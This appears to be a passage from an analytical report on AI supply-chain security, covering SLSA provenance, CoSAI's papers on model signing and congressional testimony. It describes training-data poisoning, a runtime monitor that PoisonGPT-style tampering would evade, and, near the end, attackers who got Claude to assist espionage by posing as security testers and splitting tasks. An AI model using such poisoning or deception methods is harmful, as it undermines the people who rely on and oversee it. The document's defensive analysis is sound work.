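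Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. Good provenance helps the defender use this advantage, but only if the company has kept the data, because the defender can't inspect a deleted dataset using only its hash.

### Well-documented data can still be poisoned

If an attacker plants text on a website before a developer collects it, an accurate provenance record will list the poisoned page, and all the hashes will match. An L3 build service will correctly record that the model trained on that dataset, because SLSA protects the record of the build and doesn't cover whether the training data is safe.

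Chaudhuri and colleagues partly accept this. They write that a company that tracks its data cleaning properly can detect poisoning by insiders, whose changes would show up as unexplained differences between successive versions. For poison from outside, they recommend cleaning the data early. Elsewhere, though, they claim that BAB and SLSA address nearly every risk in their paper and that cataloguing the data addresses the rest, which is too strong a claim for poison from outside. Google's 2023 suggestion that provenance would help users spot a model trained on bad data has a similar weakness, because provenance helps only when somebody already knows that the data is bad.

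Cleaning the data is also difficult. Hu and colleagues point out that because so little poison is enough, a filter has to catch almost all of it, and their most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary prose. They want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security, but consider it more practical to check the agent's actions before they run. Hansen similarly advises most companies to concentrate on what happens at runtime.

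The better argument for provenance is that it limits the damage and speeds up recovery. Once somebody identifies a bad dataset, its owner can find the affected models within hours instead of investigating all of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that automatic policies can then block the dataset before anyone spends money training on it, so the invented firm would not train a forty-first model on it.

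That defence is sound, but it applies only after someone discovers the poison. Until then, all nine models stay in service and the records don't help the firm. The discovery will probably have to come from another source, such as a data filter, a red team or a user who notices something odd.

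## How the ideas passed into CoSAI and how far they are used

Google can require its own engineers to keep provenance records, but it can't require this of other companies that publish base models, so suppliers and customers have to agree on what to record and how to check it. In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore left eight questions for the industry to settle together. Three months later, Google and 13 other organisations launched CoSAI, which could try to settle them.

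### The launch of CoSAI

*Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced the coalition at the Aspen Security Forum on July 18. Heather Adkins was a vice president of security engineering at Google, and Hansen did not sign the post. Google founded the coalition with Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. OASIS Open, a consortium that develops open standards, hosts it.

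CoSAI began with three working groups, which it calls workstreams, and has since added a fourth on AI agents. The first deals with software supply chain security for AI systems. When Adkins and Venables introduced it, they described Google's continuing work to extend SLSA provenance to AI models and said the group would build on SLSA and SSDF, the US government's framework for secure software development.

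Google's influence on CoSAI is easy to trace. Mihai Maruseac, who co-wrote the white paper, and his Google colleague John Stone edited both of CoSAI's papers on the AI supply chain. The white paper and the CoSAI papers all warn of attacks through corrupted checkpoints and recommend GUAC, a tool that collects supply-chain records from many sources so that engineers can search them. Chaudhuri and colleagues also wanted to record evaluation scores in a form nobody could alter, and CoSAI later made such scores one of its main kinds of signed claim.

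But Google shares the running of the group with other companies. The group's three leads work at Cohere, Wiz and Microsoft, and three of the second paper's five editors work at NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters. CoSAI lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the whole coalition's governing board.

The first paper, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), reflects the wider membership. The board approved it on June 12, 2025. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote mostly about making models. The CoSAI paper gives roughly equal space to companies that use somebody else's model, and it covers the applications and servers around the model as well. The contributors came from companies including Dell, IBM, Intel, PayPal and Trend Micro, though the paper doesn't identify who wrote which part.

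This addition is useful to customers who reach a model only over the internet. CoSAI advises them to ask the provider for proof that its servers run the declared configuration, signed records covering the model from development to deployment, access logs, and outside audits. The advice is sensible for a bank with a large contract, but a small company that asks for the same evidence has little means of insisting on it.

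Another addition is a check on deployed models. Engineers record which software functions a model's system normally calls during training and testing, then look for unusual calls once the model is in use. If an attacker tricks the model into sending out private data, an unexpected attempt to reach the network may reveal the attack. The method would not detect an attack like PoisonGPT, because a model can give a false answer about the moon landing without making any unusual calls.

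### What to record about training data

CoSAI's first paper recommends a manifest for training data that lists the exact version and origin of each source, hashes of the contents, how much text each source supplied, and every change the developers made before training. The paper also recommends that developers keep the same information for fine-tuning and validation data.

They should also protect the record of the mixture weights, which determine how often training draws on each source. In CoSAI's example, 80% of the training mix comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who had planted text in the forums could raise the forums' share without adding any documents. A record that listed only the datasets would not show the change, so recording the weights too is a real improvement.

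The paper also recommends that a second person review the code defining a model's structure, that developers sign checkpoints, and that companies refuse to deploy models without proper provenance. Most of this advice comes from the white paper, adapted so that other companies can adopt it.

CoSAI overstates what some of these measures do. It calls data provenance one of the most effective defences against poisoning, and it says that model signing prevents theft as well as tampering. Parts of the paper, which CoSAI describes as a living document, read like a draft. The approved text contains an unfilled placeholder where a link to more material on other security frameworks should be.

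### Three kinds of claim and three levels

The board approved the second paper, *Signing ML Artifacts*, on September 29, 2025. In it, CoSAI treats a signature as a way for a named person or organisation to make a claim about a model. The claim may be that the model has a particular hash (an integrity claim), that a particular process made it from particular inputs (a provenance claim), or that it has another property, such as a certain score on a test (a property claim).

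The user compares these claims with a written policy. For instance, a company might accept models only from five named publishers and reject any that use pickle files.

CoSAI expects organisations to adopt signing in stages:

| Level | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | Signs the finished model | A hospital supplier signs its X-ray model |
| 2. Chained signatures | Links the model's signature to those of the things it was made from | The supplier's signature leads back to the base model |
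| 3. Structured records and policy | Records how the model was made and applies rules to the record automatically | The hospital's system rejects models trained on data it doesn't trust |

CoSAI's levels rise as the records cover more, while SLSA's build levels rise as the records become harder to forge. Under CoSAI's description, a company could reach the third level with detailed records that its own engineers can falsify. A buyer would therefore need to ask how hard the records are to forge as well as what they cover.

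CoSAI acknowledges that, under the staged approach, a company at level 3 may depend on a supplier at level 1, and the company's systems then have to fall back on the simpler check. That is better than rejecting every such supplier, but the trail of records stops at the first company that doesn't keep them.

CoSAI promises publishers that signing a model makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails, which is hard to believe. A signature may help a publisher show that somebody else altered the model, but if the fault was there when the publisher signed, the signature helps the injured party prove whose model it was.

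### The eight questions

Neither CoSAI paper goes through the white paper's list of questions. Compared with that list, their recommendations leave one question open and answer most of the others only in part.

| Question from 2024 | Answer in the CoSAI papers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What should provenance contain? | A recommended list for data, with no required fields | Partly answered |
| Which format should everyone use? | OMS for signatures, but no single format for full provenance | Partly answered |
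| How and where should companies store, share and verify provenance? | Users check signed claims against a policy, but there is no agreed place to keep the records | Partly answered |
| How detailed should it be? | Versions, hashes and amounts of text for each source, with no decision on recording every example | Partly answered |
| Should developers sign datasets, and does SLSA need extra fields for them? | The signing method can extend to datasets, but there are no proposed SLSA fields | Partly answered |
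| How can developers protect training and its records if full isolation costs too much? | Trusted build systems, access controls and code review, but no substitute for isolation | Open |
| Should model hubs verify provenance themselves? | Hubs should check signatures and can check other claims | Largely answered |
| Should the industry use a bill of materials for machine learning, or provenance? | Both | Answered |

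The last answer avoids a dispute but creates some extra work. A company that keeps SLSA provenance, a model card and a bill of materials will record some facts more than once, and those records may become inconsistent.

Signing datasets has support beyond CoSAI. In a talk listed by OpenSSF (2025), Maruseac and Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer proposed combining a shared manifest for datasets and models with model cards, SLSA and bills of materials, so engineers could search them together. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper on the supply chain of open models, explores using Sigstore to prove properties of the datasets behind a model.

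It is hard to ensure that people who store the same dataset differently get the same hash for it. In 2024 Google was considering Croissant, a common format for describing datasets, as a way to do this. Neither CoSAI paper takes up the idea.

The open question, about protecting training, is the most important of the eight because every later check depends on it. CoSAI rightly tells developers to generate provenance on trusted build systems, but it doesn't explain how to build such a system for a training run that occupies thousands of processors for weeks. Researchers were still making proposals in 2026, when *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a four-page position paper, called for systems that enforce verifiable claims about how a language model was trained and released.

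CoSAI has also been slow to extend SLSA to AI models, the project that Adkins and Venables used to introduce the workstream. In its first paper, eleven months later, the group said only that it expected to "review and discuss" versions of SLSA for model development. Its second paper was about signing, for which Google and its partners already had working software. In that paper, the group anticipated signed provenance in later releases of the software.

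### What Hansen has said since 2025

In a Brunswick Review interview that seems to date from 2025, Hansen said that SAIF "became the basis" for CoSAI. This is a fair description of the coalition as a whole, since Adkins and Venables presented CoSAI as a way to put SAIF into practice, and Google later donated the framework to it, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

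SLSA and Sigstore contributed far more to CoSAI's supply-chain work than SAIF's six general elements did. CoSAI's first paper lists SAIF among several frameworks that pay too little attention to model provenance, cryptographic checks and pretrained models from untrusted sources. Two of the paper's three editors worked at Google.

When asked how Google protects the models themselves, Hansen compared the task to Google's work on open-source software, where users need to know where a package comes from, what is in it and whether it has flaws. For AI, he stressed model cards and similar cards for data, and didn't mention signatures. CoSAI plans to standardise model cards so computers can read them, and to let developers sign the claims in them. Without a signature, users have little protection against someone editing the card.

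Hansen testified to two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security on December 17, 2025. In his written testimony, he said that CoSAI had made significant strides in several areas, listing software supply chain security for AI systems first. He did not name SLSA or model signing.

His spoken answers, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), don't name them either. Representative Seth Magaziner asked the witnesses what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate safeguards, and suggested a national baseline. In reply, Hansen described SAIF and CoSAI, and said the coalition was releasing open-source implementations and helping to set standards. He did not say whether any of it should be compulsory.

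Another member, Troy Carter, asked why the United States should keep working with allies on AI guidance. Hansen recalled that grain leaving Ukraine by rail had to change trains at the Polish border because the tracks differed in width. He wanted American technology to be "the railroad gauge of the 21st Century". Hansen used the comparison to argue for the adoption of American products, though it also suits common formats for signatures and provenance fairly well.

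After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw asked Hansen in writing how cloud providers could contribute to the secure development of AI. His reply covered data governance, privacy, risk reviews during product development, and private releases of models to gather feedback. It didn't mention signing models or recording their provenance, though these supply-chain measures were relevant to the question.

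This doesn't show that he has changed his mind. The hearing was mainly about attackers who use AI, and Hansen spent most of his time urging defenders to use it too. When a member asked what the government should do first with limited resources, he answered "modernization", meaning replacing old systems. His public argument for supply-chain security in AI still comes mostly from what he said in 2023.

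### Who signs their models

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. According to CoSAI's second paper, since March 2025 the company has signed every model of its own that it publishes in its NGC Catalog, using OMS, the format it helped develop. NVIDIA says that adding the signatures to its publishing process was seamless and that NGC was the first major model hub to offer verifiable trust at scale. If that is right, Hugging Face and Kaggle were not yet doing the same when the paper came out.

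NVIDIA had an easier task than public model hubs do, because it controls both the models and the catalogue and could decide on its own to sign everything. Signing on a public hub depends on persuading a very large number of independent developers. Google's plan in 2024 was to build signing into training frameworks and the upload process, so that developers would have to do almost nothing. This seems the most promising approach, given how few developers used the GPG signatures that Hugging Face already offered.

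The number of signed models also does not show how many users are protected, because a signature protects only users who check it. Neither CoSAI nor NVIDIA reports how many do. OASIS Open said in November 2025 that the question was no longer whether to implement model signing but how quickly organisations could adopt it, but it gave no adoption rate to support this. It reported that CoSAI had grown to more than 40 industry partners, though a company can join without signing any models.

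Basic records still seem to be missing. In April 2026, Cisco, a founding member of CoSAI, released an open-source tool for verifying the origins of AI models. Underhill (2026), in *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security*, writes that many organisations still can't see where their models come from or how they have been modified. They would need such a tool much less if suppliers routinely provided signed provenance.

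### The objection that nobody has to comply

Tzoumas (2026) makes a related criticism in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, a paper on AI for national security. She writes that frameworks for recording provenance exist, but documentation remains "optional and uneven". Suppliers don't have to disclose it to the government, and defence buyers don't require any single standard.

CoSAI says users should set their own rules. It argues that this makes it easier to react to a compromise, because a company can stop trusting a publisher without waiting for a central authority. CoSAI also expects publishers with good security to gain market share, especially in regulated industries, where automatic checks would speed up the approval of new models.

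The flexibility is an advantage while the formats are still changing, because a law passed in 2024 might have required the wrong ones. The market argument is weaker because it depends on buyers asking for signatures and checking them. If few do, a publisher gains little by signing, and buyers then have few signed models to choose from. Free software of the kind Hansen described to Magaziner reduces the cost of signing but doesn't give publishers a reason to sign.

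Large buyers could give suppliers a reason to document the AI models in their products. At the same hearing, Michael Coates, a founding partner of Seven Hill Ventures, proposed that software contracts require a bill of materials stating which AI models a product uses, where they were created and how they were trained. Only suppliers who wanted those contracts would have to comply. Buyers would still need a way to check the answers, such as signed provenance, since a supplier can fill in a form incorrectly.

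Two cases that witnesses raised at the hearing show what such requirements could and couldn't achieve. Neither involved a known break-in to a model's supply chain. In the first, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese Communist Party used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. The attackers sometimes told Claude they were running legitimate security tests, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the committee that the attackers had not infiltrated the company. They were misusing the genuine model, so its signature would have been valid and its provenance correct. Monitoring caught them within two weeks of the first confirmed attacks.

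In the second case, Coates cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced code with more security flaws when the request mentioned Tibet or certain other politically sensitive subjects. Coates allowed that this might be an unintended result of the training data. A signature would only have confirmed that the model came from DeepSeek. A bill of materials would have shown buyers which products contained the model, so that they could respond once CrowdStrike published its findings.
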